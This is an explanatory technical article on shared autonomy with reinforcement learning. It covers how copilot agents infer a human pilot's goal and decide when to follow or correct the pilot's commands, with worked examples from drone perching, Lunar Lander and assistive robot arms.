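# Shared autonomy with reinforcement learning: agents that assist a human controller

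## What is shared autonomy, and why use reinforcement learning for it?

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated agent control a machine at the same time, such as a drone, robot arm or prosthetic limb. The person steers throughout, and the agent adjusts or overrides individual commands as they come in. Researchers use shared autonomy when neither does the job well alone, typically because the person struggles with fine motor control and the agent lacks information about what the person wants.

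Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up a task that isolates this split. A volunteer has 30 seconds to land a small quadrotor on a square pad in an indoor room, with the drone's camera pointing at a particular object at the end. The experimenters name the object at the start of each attempt: a red chair, a gray chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door. The volunteer flies by keyboard and sees only the picture from the drone's camera, which makes it easy to point the camera but hard to find the pad. The agent gets the positions of the drone and the pad from a motion-capture system, so it has little trouble flying there and landing. But nothing in its sensor readings indicates which object the volunteer has to film, so on its own it can land perfectly and still fail the task. Reddy and colleagues call this the perching task, since a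 drone parked at a chosen vantage point could serve as a security camera.

The *pilot* is the person, or a program that stands in for a person during an experiment, and the *copilot* is the agent. The *control input*, written $u$, is whatever the pilot sends at each moment, here a key press such as "rotate clockwise". When the input is a suggested action, it is usually written $a^h$. *Private information* is what the pilot knows and the copilot cannot observe, usually the goal $g$ of the current attempt. During the flight, the copilot can learn about this information only through the control input. For example, if the pilot keeps rotating the drone clockwise, the copilot can infer something about where the target is.

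Some authors use "shared autonomy" more broadly. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026), for example, includes systems in which the machine proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it before the machine acts. In the perching task, the pilot's key press and the copilot's output together determine what the drone does next, with no approval step.

### The reinforcement learning it needs

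Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards behavior that scores well. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment. In the perching task, the copilot observes it as ten numbers covering the drone's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and its horizontal offset from the pad. The *action* $a$ is what the machine executes next. The drone has 18 possible actions, each combining one of six movements (left, right, forward, back, descend, hover) with clockwise, counter-clockwise or no rotation.

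The *transition* distribution $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Roboticists also call it the dynamics. The *reward* $r = R(s, a, s')$ scores a single step. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent tries to find one with a high expected return.

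The *action value* $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. An agent with accurate values for the best policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can choose the available action with the highest value. Q-learning, the algorithm that Reddy and colleagues built on, estimates these values from experience by moving $Q(s, a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. This formula doesn't contain $T$, because the agent learns from transitions it has experienced and doesn't need a model that predicts them, so the method is called *model-free*. In "deep" reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the values; the network in the perching task had only two hidden layers of 64 units. Q-values also suit shared autonomy because they score every available action, including the pilot's choice, and so give a measure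 of how much expected return would be lost by letting the pilot's key press through.

A copilot cannot see the whole state, although everything above assumes that the agent can. The full state is the pair $(s, g)$, where $g$ is the pilot's goal. The copilot receives only $s$ and the pilot's control input $u$, which depends on the goal through the pilot's policy, $\pi_h(u \mid s, g)$. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Because the goal changes from one attempt to the next, the copilot still needs the pilot after training, unlike an agent that has learned a person's wishes from feedback and can then act alone.

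### From remote handling to goal inference

Reddy's (2018) plain-language account of the same work, *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, traces the idea back to the engineer Ray Goertz, whose linked mechanical arms of 1949 let an operator handle radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. Operating a machine at a distance is called *teleoperation*. Direct teleoperation is hard because the operator does all the work through an interface that is often noisy and may offer fewer independent movements than the robot has. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, also list poor viewpoints, delay and the mismatch between a human body and a robot's as difficulties. By 1963 Goertz had proposed manipulators that could turn a crank properly even when the operator's inputs were imprecise. Dragan and Srinivasa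 (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, count this among the first instances of assistance.

Many such schemes followed, which pushed the arm away from obstacles, held it to a predefined path, or took over once the hand came close to an object. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that these are versions of one formula, and developed the idea further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). The robot executes $(1 - w)U + wP$, where $U$ is the position the user's input calls for, $P$ is the position the software predicts the user wants next, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. (They call the weight α, which later work uses for something else.) To get $P$, the software first guesses the goal from the motion so far and then computes a path to it. The weight should depend on confidence in the guess, and one simple measure of confidence rises as the arm nears the predicted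 object.

In a 2012 study by Dragan and Srinivasa, eight users steered a robot arm to grasp objects while software guessed which object they wanted and assisted them. The assistance was either timid, never fully taking over, or aggressive, taking over once confidence in the guess passed a threshold. Aggressive assistance was faster on hard tasks when the guess was right, but it hurt performance when the guess was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive mode is better overall only if the robot guesses wrong in less than 16% of cases.

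Policy blending of this kind also gives little help until one goal stands out. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoided this problem by treating the task as a POMDP and helping with all the goals at once. Their software keeps a probability $b(g)$ for each goal on a list and updates it by Bayes' rule, so a goal becomes more probable when the user's inputs are ones that a person heading there would plausibly make. Only the user's inputs count as evidence, because if the robot's own movements counted too, moving towards the most likely goal would make that goal seem even more likely.

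To choose an action, the software computes $Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s, a, u)$, the expected cost of an action averaged over the goals, and moves in the direction that lowers it. If a canteen, a block and a cup all lie ahead of the robot's hand, moving forward is right whichever one the user is after, so the robot can start before the goal is clear. Solving a POMDP exactly is generally intractable. Hindsight optimization approximates the solution by assuming that the goal will become known at the next step, which makes the calculation fast enough for live control. Because of this assumption, the robot never moves just to gather information about the user's goal, but Javdani and colleagues thought users would find such probing frustrating anyway.

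A study of ten people grasping those three objects compared the method with policy blending. Participants finished faster and with less input using the new method. Their ratings slightly favored policy blending, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What these methods had to know in advance

Javdani and colleagues' formulation assumes that the dynamics $T$, the set of possible goals, and the user's policy $\pi_h$ (how a person behaves given a goal) are all known. Reddy and colleagues point out that goal-inference methods tended to assume some combination of the three. Each assumption is reasonable for a robot arm reaching across a table, but any of them may not hold.

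Planning a path to every goal requires knowing what each action will do. Javdani and colleagues could treat the motion of an arm through free air as deterministic, but the outcome of threading a nut onto a bolt depends on friction and contact forces. More generally, as Reddy and colleagues note, fitting a dynamics model that is accurate everywhere can be harder than learning to perform the task.

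A list of goals works when the goals are objects on a table, but Reddy gives the example of a drone pilot filming a herd of animals who decides mid-flight to follow the ones that look injured. The pilot would recognize good footage but could not have listed the possible targets beforehand. When the real goal is missing from the list, a system that blends its help with the user's input can make things worse. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) includes a test in which the user headed for an unlisted goal by a route that passed near a listed one. The blending method took control and moved towards the listed goal, and the user had to fight it. The paper's method still infers goals, but it checks whether any known goal explains the user's motion, gives the user full control if none does, and can then learn the new goal.

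The user model is probably the least reliable of the three. The system uses a model of human behavior to work backwards from a person's inputs to the goal that would have produced them, so if people err in ways the model leaves out, it can infer the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move the arm one joint at a time, which no model based on short paths would predict. Javdani and colleagues assumed that people steer as though there were no assistance, but some of their participants let the robot do most of the moving and gave just enough input to correct it. The method still made people faster, so assistance can help even when the user model is wrong, but it is hard to say in advance how wrong the model can be before the assistance becomes harmful.

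### What model-free learning removes and what it costs

Reddy and colleagues proposed dropping all three requirements: the dynamics model, the goal list and the user model. Their copilot treats the pilot's control input as one more sensor reading and learns Q-values for its actions directly, with reward as the only supervision. It isn't told that a clockwise key press means the target lies clockwise, but it can learn this because attempts in which it acted on that connection tended to succeed. In principle, the same procedure can adapt to a pilot with odd habits, provided that the habits carry information.

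Researchers still use goal inference. Reddy and colleagues found it better to use a goal list and a user model when both exist and the model is roughly correct. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a controller that infers the user's intent and shifts authority between human and machine according to how uncertain that inference is. Other recent systems, such as those *SAPS* (2026) surveys, build on learned policies and generative models. The model-free formulation is also still in use. Sha and colleagues trained their copilot for nut threading, gear meshing and peg insertion without giving it the dynamics, the set of goals or the pilot's policy.

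Most of the 2018 experiments used Lunar Lander, a simpler test than the drone. In this video game from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot observes eight state variables, which give the lander's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and whether each leg is touching the ground. It has six actions, since the steering can be left, right or off while the main engine is on or off. The game places the landing site at random along the ground for each attempt. The player can see the flags, but the copilot's eight variables don't include their position. The private information is therefore where to land, whereas in the perching task the copilot is given the landing pad's position but not the direction the camera should face. An attempt ends when the lander crashes,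 leaves the screen or comes to rest, or after 1,000 steps at 50 steps a second.

Each attempt lasts at most 20 seconds, but training takes many of them. With simulated pilots, the copilots in the 2018 paper trained for between 236 and 800 attempts. At full length, 800 attempts would take about four and a half hours of continuous play, for a simple game with six actions. Reddy calls the amount of data the method needs a major weakness. The standard solution is to do much of the training in simulation, as both Reddy's group and Sha's did, but this requires a simulator good enough for the skill to carry over to the real machine. In practice, then, engineers often end up supplying a model of the dynamics, even though the learning algorithm may not need one.

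Learning from reward also requires a source of reward. Software that has a list of goals can check whether the machine has reached one. Without such a list, a person who knows the private information must judge the result. In the perching task, an experimenter pressed a button at the end of each attempt to record whether the camera was on the right object. One judgment per flight gives little guidance to a learner choosing among 18 actions at every step, so Reddy and colleagues added a hand-written term that penalized distance from the landing pad. The designers thus told the copilot where to land and left it to work out only where the pilot wanted to look.

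## How does the human's control input become part of the agent's state?

The copilot can receive either an estimate of the pilot's goal, inferred from the pilot's key presses, or the raw key presses, which it learns to interpret. Both approaches start from the same partially observable formulation.

### The goal as a hidden part of the state

In the full state $(s, g)$, the machine's actions change $s$ but not $g$, because the formulation assumes that the pilot chooses a goal before the attempt and keeps it until the end. The transition distribution for the pair is therefore $T(s' \mid s, a)$ with $g$ unchanged.

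A POMDP also needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Here the observation model is the pilot's policy $\pi_h(u \mid s, g)$, because the control input is the only part of the copilot's observation that depends on the hidden goal.

When input $u$ arrives in state $s$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b(g)$, the probability of each goal:

$$b'(g) \propto \pi_h(u \mid s, g)\, b(g)$$

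The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1.

This formula leaves out the dynamics. A full update would also multiply by $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of the machine's latest movement, but it is the same for every goal and cancels when the belief is rescaled. Inferring a goal therefore requires a list of goals and a user model but no dynamics model, which is why Reddy and colleagues could combine Bayesian inference with model-free learning.

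A common user model assumes that people mostly send inputs that bring the machine closer to their goal, and that larger errors are exponentially rarer. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) use $\pi_h(u \mid s, g) \propto e^{-\beta c}$ for a person steering a cursor. The cost $c$ measures how far the input departs from the best one, mainly in direction and partly in size, and $\beta$ sets how closely people stick to the best input. They tuned the model on 1,968 cursor paths with known goals. Even on this simple task, the model identified the right goal only 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, rising to 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% at three quarters, when tested on 194 held-out paths.

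### An illustration with two landing pads

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a control input can help. A drone can land on either of two pads, and the pilot is equally likely to want each one. Flying alone, the pilot lands on the intended pad in 30% of attempts. The copilot lands where it aims 95% of the time, but its sensors don't show which pad the pilot wants. The pilot can signal "left" or "right", and each signal is correct 80% of the time.

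Without a signal, the copilot has to guess, so the team succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If the copilot follows one signal, the team succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The pilot's poor flying doesn't matter here because the copilot does all the flying.

If the pilot sends three independent signals, the majority is correct with probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, and the team's success rate rises to 0.851.

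| Information about the pilot's choice | Aims at the intended pad | Lands on the intended pad |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| One signal | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Majority of three signals | 0.896 | 0.851 |
| Goal known | 1 | 0.95 |

The Bayesian update also favors the pad that the majority of signals indicate. Each signal multiplies the odds in favor of its pad by four, so three matching signals give odds of 64 to 1, and a two-to-one split gives 4 to 1. Two signals are no better than one, because the second either agrees with the first and leaves the copilot's choice unchanged, or disagrees and makes the odds even again.

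The copilot has to remember all three signals to benefit from them. A copilot that reacts only to the latest signal stays at 0.76 however many the pilot sends. The signals also have to be independent. A pilot who holds down the wrong key for a second repeats one mistake many times, and a copilot that counts each repetition as new evidence will become very confident in the wrong pad.

### Joining the input to the observation

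Reddy and colleagues gave their copilot an *extended state*, $\tilde{s} = [s, u]$, which appends information from the pilot, $u$, to the copilot's observation, $s$. They tried three versions, which differ in what $u$ contains and how much the designers have to know.

Most of the experiments used the raw input, so $u$ is the action $a^h$ that the pilot suggests. This version needs neither a list of goals nor a user model.

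If the designers know the possible goals but not how the pilot behaves, $u$ can be a predicted goal $\hat{g}$. A separate long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, predicts the goal from the sequence of states and inputs so far. It is trained on data collected from the user.

If the designers also have a user model, they can use Bayes' rule to infer the most probable goal and set $u$ to that goal. To get the model, Reddy and colleagues trained a separate Q-function that takes the goal as an input, and assumed that people choose higher-value actions more often, an approach called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

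They compared the three versions on Lunar Lander with one simulated pilot, the lagging pilot. This program is given the landing site and flies well, except that at every step it has an 85% chance of repeating its previous action. Bayesian inference gave the highest success rates, followed by the predicted goal and then the raw input. The size of the benefit depended on the pilot tolerance α, which sets how poor the pilot's action can be before the copilot overrides it.

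The lagging pilot favors the Bayesian version, because that version's user model assumes near-optimal flying, which is almost correct for this pilot. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a pilot whose habits such a model would predict poorly. Both goal-inferring versions also use evidence from the whole attempt, while the raw version receives only the current key press, so part of their advantage may come from memory rather than from knowledge of the goals or the pilot.

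### The pilot as part of the environment

Once $u$ is part of the state, the pilot is part of the copilot's environment. After the copilot acts, the machine moves to $s'$, and the pilot sees the result and sends a new input $u'$. The probability of the next extended state is

$$P(s', u' \mid s, u, a, g) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; \pi_h(u' \mid s', g)$$

where $a$ is the action that the machine executes. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, write out a version of this in which the executed action is the pilot's action plus a correction from the copilot. A model-free learner doesn't need to know either factor, as long as it trains with a pilot at the controls.

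If the copilot could see the goal, the state $(s, u, g)$ would have the *Markov property*, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Standard Q-learning relies on this. Since the goal is hidden, the best available prediction averages over the possible goals:

$$P(s', u' \mid \text{history}, a) = T(s' \mid s, a) \sum_g b(g)\, \pi_h(u' \mid s', g)$$

Here $b$ is the belief after all the inputs so far. Two attempts can have the same $s$ and $u$ but different beliefs, so $(s, u)$ is generally not Markov. In the two-pad example, a single "left" signal favors the left pad by 4 to 1, but a "left" that follows two "rights" leaves the right pad ahead by 4 to 1. A copilot that receives only the latest signal can't distinguish these cases. Adding $b$ to the extended state would solve the problem, but computing $b$ requires a user model and a goal list.

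Past inputs should therefore help. Reddy and colleagues agreed in principle, but found that a memoryless copilot did better than a recurrent one on their tasks. They still listed memory as an open need, because inferring intent will require it in general, and suggested either feeding the network several past frames or adding recurrent connections.

The memoryless copilot may have succeeded for several reasons. The physical state partly reflects earlier inputs, since if the lander is drifting left, the pilot has probably been steering left. The pilot also watches the screen and corrects errors, so the latest input is often enough to choose the next movement, even if it gives little information about the exact landing site. A recurrent network would also have to learn more from the same few hundred attempts.

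Sha and colleagues' 2026 copilot for threading nuts and inserting pegs is memoryless too. Its pilot sends a complete target position and orientation for the gripper at each moment. This reveals much more than a key press does, so memory would probably help less.

Memory is likely to matter more when there are several similar goals. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2022) helps people land a drone on one of several platforms, without knowing in advance how many there are or where they are. *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020) describes an earlier version, which 33 people tried in simulation. How often they landed on the correct platform depended on how well the assistant estimated their intent, and participants also raised concerns about its consistency. To address these problems, the newer version adds an LSTM cell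 and gives the network the previous state and the assistant's previous action as well as the current input. In a study of 28 people with a real drone, the success rate was 51.4% without the assistant and 98.2% with it. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to memory, because the group also changed the vision system, the simulated pilots and the training method.

Backman and colleagues changed the training method to use the POMDP's structure. They used an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good those actions are. Only the actor is used after training, so the critic can rely on information that would be unavailable in a real flight. They gave the critic the simulated pilot's goal, which makes its problem fully observable, while the actor still has to work from the pilot's inputs. They report that this made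 training much faster and improved the resulting policy.

Another option is to give the copilot a job that doesn't depend on the goal. Schaff and Walter train theirs to prevent crashes while correcting the pilot as little as possible, and let the pilot decide where to go. They describe this as removing the need to infer the goal. Knowing the goal could still help the copilot predict a crash, because the goal affects what the pilot will do next, but the copilot can often tell from speed and tilt alone that a crash is near.

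### When the input is uninformative or changes its meaning

The extended state helps only if the input depends on the goal. If the pilot in the two-pad example signals at random, the belief stays at 50–50 no matter how many signals arrive, and the success rate goes back to 0.475.

An input that is usually wrong can be as useful as one that is usually right, if the copilot has learned how to interpret it. If the pilot names the correct pad only 20% of the time, the copilot can aim for the other pad and succeed 76% of the time, the same as with a pilot who is right 80% of the time. But if the pilot's accuracy drops from 80% to 20% after the copilot is trained, and the copilot keeps following the input, the team succeeds only 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of the time. The copilot would then do better to ignore the pilot.

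A pilot whose behavior changes makes the environment *non-stationary*. Because $\pi_h$ is part of the transition probabilities, the same action in the same extended state now leads to different results, and the Q-values learned in training are out of date.

Reddy and colleagues also trained copilots with one simulated pilot and tested them with another. Their sensor pilot fires a side thruster in the direction of the landing site but never uses the main engine. It always crashes on its own, but its inputs still indicate where the landing site is. A copilot trained with the sensor pilot landed successfully with it in 46% of 100 test attempts. One trained with the lagging pilot never landed successfully with the sensor pilot.

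The training partner mattered much less with the lagging pilot. A copilot trained without pilot input succeeded in 29% of attempts with the lagging pilot, compared with 31% for a copilot trained with that pilot. The first copilot could not have learned what an input implies about the landing site. It probably helped because the control-sharing rule lets reasonable pilot actions through, and the lagging pilot's actions are usually reasonable. The control input can therefore be useful both as evidence about the goal and as a suggestion to carry out, but a copilot needs to learn the pilot's habits only to use it as evidence.

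A pilot can also start going along with the assistance during an attempt. Backman and colleagues simulate this with pilots whose estimate of the target shifts in the direction the assistant is steering. Such a pilot's inputs partly repeat the assistant's guess, so an assistant that treated them as new evidence would become overconfident in that guess. Sha and colleagues mention a similar limitation, since they train their copilot assuming that people act the same way with or without assistance.

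### Learned latent actions

So far, the pilot's input has had the same form as the machine's actions. That isn't possible when a person steers a robot arm with seven joints using a joystick with two axes. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, address this with a decoder, a function that turns the joystick position $z$ into a full arm movement:

$$a^h = \phi(z, s, b)$$

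The decoder uses the state of the arm and the belief $b$ over a known list of goals to interpret the joystick input, so the same movement can mean different things at different times. While several goals are still likely, pushing the joystick moves the arm towards one or another. Once $b$ gives a high probability that the user wants the tofu, for instance, the same push might tilt the fork to cut a piece. The user's input also updates the belief.

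The decoder learns from demonstrations, without any reward. A person guides the arm by hand through the task, and an autoencoder (a neural network) learns to compress each movement into one or two numbers and to reconstruct it from those numbers together with the arm's state $s$ and the goal probabilities $b$. In use, the joystick supplies the compressed numbers. The software then blends the decoded movement with an action of its own, $\sum_g b(g)(g - s)$, which pulls the arm towards each goal in proportion to its probability.

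One problem with this design is that a confident belief can trap the user. The decoder may no longer offer any joystick position that leads to another goal, so a user who changes their mind can't get there. Jeon and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users who moved towards one coffee cup and then switched to another. If they switched late, they couldn't get away from the first cup. Jeon and colleagues therefore changed what the autoencoder minimizes to

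$$\|e_a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g p(g) \log p(g)$$

where $e_a$ is the error in reconstructing a movement, $p(g)$ is the share of joystick positions that lead towards goal $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is lowest when every goal is equally easy to reach. With this addition, the simulated users could switch cups. It addresses only goals that the arm has already learned to reach. For a cup in a new place, the software treats the situation as an equivalent one involving a familiar cup, and in tests the final error grew by about 11% of the distance between the two.

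Ten students then used the arm to cut and scoop tofu, and to stab a marshmallow and take it through icing and rice. The demonstrations took 20 minutes. Participants were fastest with both latent actions and assistance towards the goal. Assistance kept the arm close to the right plate, while latent actions let people change the angle of the fork between stabbing and scooping. People with assistance but ordinary joystick control kept the fork at the stabbing angle. All the participants were able-bodied, and Jeon and colleagues expect noisier input from the people such arms are meant for.

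### Longer histories, whole beliefs and gaze

Many recent systems use more than the latest input. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes ARAS, a system by Rabiee and colleagues for people who can give only limited input. ARAS uses a short window of commands and an overhead camera image to update a belief about the goal. A deep Q-network then chooses the robot's action. As in the Bayesian version from 2018, the inference module outputs only the most likely goal.

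A single best guess leaves out how uncertain the guess is. The copilot receives the same $\hat{g}$ whether the two leading goals have probabilities of 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%. BRACE, the system that Farhadi and colleagues built around their cursor model, gives the policy the whole belief instead. The policy learns through reinforcement how to weight the user's input against the output of an expert program. Training also adjusts the belief module to avoid the errors that hurt performance most.

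Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor to targets among obstacles. They succeeded in 72.1% of attempts without assistance, 89.8% with a 2018-style copilot that used raw input, and 98.3% with BRACE. BRACE also had a list of goals, a user model tuned on labeled data and an expert program that supplied good paths, so these results don't establish whether goal inference is better than raw input.

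Two tests by Farhadi and colleagues help show what the belief contributes. When they replaced it with equal probabilities for every goal, the average completion time rose from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds. When they kept the belief module but did not let it adapt while the policy was learning, the time was 4.13 seconds. If the two tests are comparable, the frozen belief was worse than no belief. Their explanation is that probabilities can be accurate on average and still lead the controller to help at the wrong moments.

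They also derive a formula for the advantage of using the whole belief over a best guess. As written, though, the formula compares their policy with one that knows the true goal, so it measures how much performance is lost to uncertainty, not how much is gained over guessing. In principle, the whole belief should still be at least as useful as a best guess, since a policy can always work out the best guess from it.

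Gaze provides evidence that doesn't pass through the controls at all. The system in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* tracks the operator's eyes as they use a joystick to pick objects out of a box. Its belief update multiplies two likelihoods:

$$b_t(g) \propto P(M_t \mid g)\, P(Z_t \mid g)\, b_{t-1}(g)$$

$M_t$ is the direction of the joystick command and $Z_t$ is where the operator is looking, counting only steady fixations of at least 100 milliseconds. Gaze can distinguish between objects that lie in the same direction from the gripper, which the joystick alone can't do. The formula assumes that gaze and joystick errors are independent for a given goal. If someone looks at the wrong object and therefore steers towards it, the update counts one mistake twice.

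In a study with 20 participants, this system cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% compared with two alternatives. Those relied on distance to the target and also divided control differently, so the result doesn't show how much gaze contributed. The controller plans with a model of the robot instead of using reinforcement learning, but a learning copilot could include the same belief in its extended state.

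Other systems infer intent from video or body movement. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes several, including CASPER, which infers a skill and an object from the visual history of a session and asks the user to confirm before it acts. AHEAD uses hand and head movements to predict what a person will grasp and where they will put it. *I See What You Want* itself proposes predicting the current action separately from its goal, because the same action can serve different goals. For example, someone who picks up a cup may want to fill it or put it away, and they would need different help in each case.

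*GUIDER* (2026) tests a method that estimates which area an operator is heading for and then which object they want to handle. The paper runs the method on replayed recordings of people controlling a real robot. This shows how the method performs on real sensor data and human input, but not how assistance would change the operators' later inputs, because people in a recording can't respond to it.

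## How does the agent decide when to follow the human and when to correct them?

Reddy and colleagues argue against letting a copilot take its own best action at every step and use the pilot's input only as evidence about the goal, even if its action values are accurate. Their reason is that people rely on seeing the effects of their own commands. Someone steering a lander presses left, watches how far it moves and adjusts the next press. If the copilot keeps doing something else, the pilot can't tell whether the last press was too short, too late or ignored. The pilot's input then gets worse, and the copilot has no other evidence about where to land.

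People may also dislike losing control even when the assistance works. In Javdani and colleagues' grasping study, participants described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

The *control-sharing rule* turns the pilot's input and the copilot's output into the action that the machine executes. Shekhar and colleagues recommend specifying this rule separately from the model of how the machine moves, so that designers can change the rule without rewriting the model. Some designs apply the rule to the copilot's learned action values. Others build it into the training objective, so that the copilot learns when to hold back.

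### The tolerance rule

The 2018 copilot executes the action most similar to the pilot's among those that are nearly as good as the best one. The pilot tolerance α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much worse than the best action the chosen one may be.

The copilot first computes $Q(\tilde{s}, a)$ for every available action. The extended state $\tilde{s}$ includes the pilot's input, so these values already reflect what the key press suggests about the goal. It then subtracts the lowest value from all of them:

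$$Q'(\tilde{s}, a) = Q(\tilde{s}, a) - \min_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}, a')$$

An action is acceptable if

$$Q'(\tilde{s}, a) \ge (1 - \alpha)\, Q'(\tilde{s}, a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest value. Similarity in Lunar Lander is the number of parts that two actions have in common. For example, "left, main engine on" and "left, main engine off" match in one part out of two.

Suppose a simplified lander has four actions with values of 10, 8, 4 and −2, and the pilot chooses the third. (The numbers are invented.)

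| Action | $Q$ | $Q'$ | Parts matching the pilot's action | Acceptable at α = 0.2 | Acceptable at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, engine off | 10 | 12 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Left, engine off | 8 | 10 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left, engine on (pilot's choice) | 4 | 6 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Right, engine on | −2 | 0 | 1 | No | No |

At α = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so the copilot replaces the pilot's action. It executes "left, engine off" even though another action has a higher value, because that choice keeps the pilot's steering and changes only the engine. At α = 0.6, the cutoff drops to 4.8, so the copilot executes the pilot's action.

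At α = 0, the cutoff is 12. Only the best action reaches it, so the copilot has full control. At α = 1, the cutoff is 0, so every action is acceptable. The acceptable action closest to the pilot's is then the pilot's own, which gives the pilot full control.

Without the subtraction, the rule could reject every action when the values are negative. If the best action were worth −10 and α were 0.2, the cutoff would be 0.8 × −10 = −8, and even the best action would fail to reach it. Reddy and colleagues chose this form of the rule because it makes the same decisions if designers multiply all the action values by a positive number or add a constant to them.

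### A bad option can loosen the rule

The subtraction also makes the cutoff depend on the worst available action. The calculations that follow extend the invented example and do not come from the 2018 paper. The condition for an acceptable action can be rearranged as

$$Q(\tilde{s}, a^*) - Q(\tilde{s}, a) \le \alpha\,\big[Q(\tilde{s}, a^*) - \min_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}, a')\big]$$

The copilot therefore accepts only actions whose value falls short of the best action's by at most α times the gap between the best and worst values. In the example, the gap is 12, so at α = 0.2 the shortfall can be up to 2.4.

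Adding a fifth action worth −100, such as cutting all power, increases the gap to 110 and the permitted shortfall to 22, so all four original actions become acceptable at α = 0.2. The copilot now executes "left, engine on", which it replaced before, even though the values of that action and the better alternatives have not changed. The pilot has more control only because an option that nobody would choose was added. To get the original decisions back, the designers would have to reduce α to between about 0.02 and 0.05.

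The gap also varies during an attempt. Close to the ground, where one bad thrust can cause a crash, it may be wide, so the copilot allows larger mistakes. High up, where there is plenty of time to recover from any of the three actions, the values might be 10, 9.99 and 9.98. At α = 0.2, the copilot would then override a pilot who chose the second action, even though its value is only 0.01 below the best. A fixed limit on the shortfall would avoid both problems, but designers would have to choose a new limit whenever they rescaled the reward.

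The copilot's estimate of the worst action's value may also be one of its least reliable. Reddy and colleagues used the tolerance rule both during training and afterwards. For any α below 1, the copilot never executes the lowest-valued action unless all the values are equal, so it gets no new experience to correct that estimate.

Another limitation is that the rule is applied to each step separately. A Q-value is calculated as if the best actions will follow, but the pilot may send another slightly poor action a fiftieth of a second later. If the permitted shortfall is 2.4 and every action falls short by 1, the copilot never steps in. After 100 steps, or two seconds of play, the team has lost about 100 points compared with the best possible play, ignoring discounting.

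### Choosing the tolerance

The best α depends on how the pilot behaves. In simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that α = 0 worked best with the sensor pilot, which never fires the main engine, so its inputs are useful evidence but bad commands. An α of about 0.5 worked best with the lagging pilot and with a noisy pilot that sometimes takes a random action, since both usually suggest sensible actions.

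These simulated pilots don't react when the copilot ignores them, so the tests show how good each pilot's suggestions are. They can't check the original argument for the rule, which was that following the pilot keeps a person's input informative.

For human players of Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues set α to 0.6, judging by the game's difficulty and an average player's skill. The game normally treats pressing no key as a command to coast, but the player may only be leaving control to the copilot. So the researchers set α to 0 whenever no key was down and added a separate key for deliberate coasting. Participants found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it kept the lander stable by slowing the descent too much.

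In the perching task, α was 1 while the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the drone obeyed every key press and the copilot flew whenever the pilot let go. Pilots adapted by first rotating the camera towards the target, then letting the copilot fly to the pad. Both studies compared assisted and solo flying only at these settings of α, so it's unclear how much the pilots' input would have deteriorated if α had been 0 throughout.

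### Adding a correction to the pilot's action

The tolerance rule has to compare every available action, which is easy with six actions but impossible when thrust can take any value in a range. Schaff and Walter instead have the copilot add a *residual action*, or correction, to the pilot's:

$$a = a_h + a_r$$

If the pilot asks for a thrust of 0.9 and the copilot adds −0.3, the engine fires at 0.6. The copilot learns a policy $\pi_r$ that makes the corrections as small as possible while keeping the return above a floor $d$:

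$$\min_{\pi_r} \mathbb{E}\big[\|a_r\|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d$$

Here $\|a_r\|$ is the size of the correction, and $J(\pi_r)$ is the expected return from a general reward for things any pilot would want, such as not crashing. The floor applies to the return from a whole attempt, so a long series of small mistakes counts against it even if each one is harmless.

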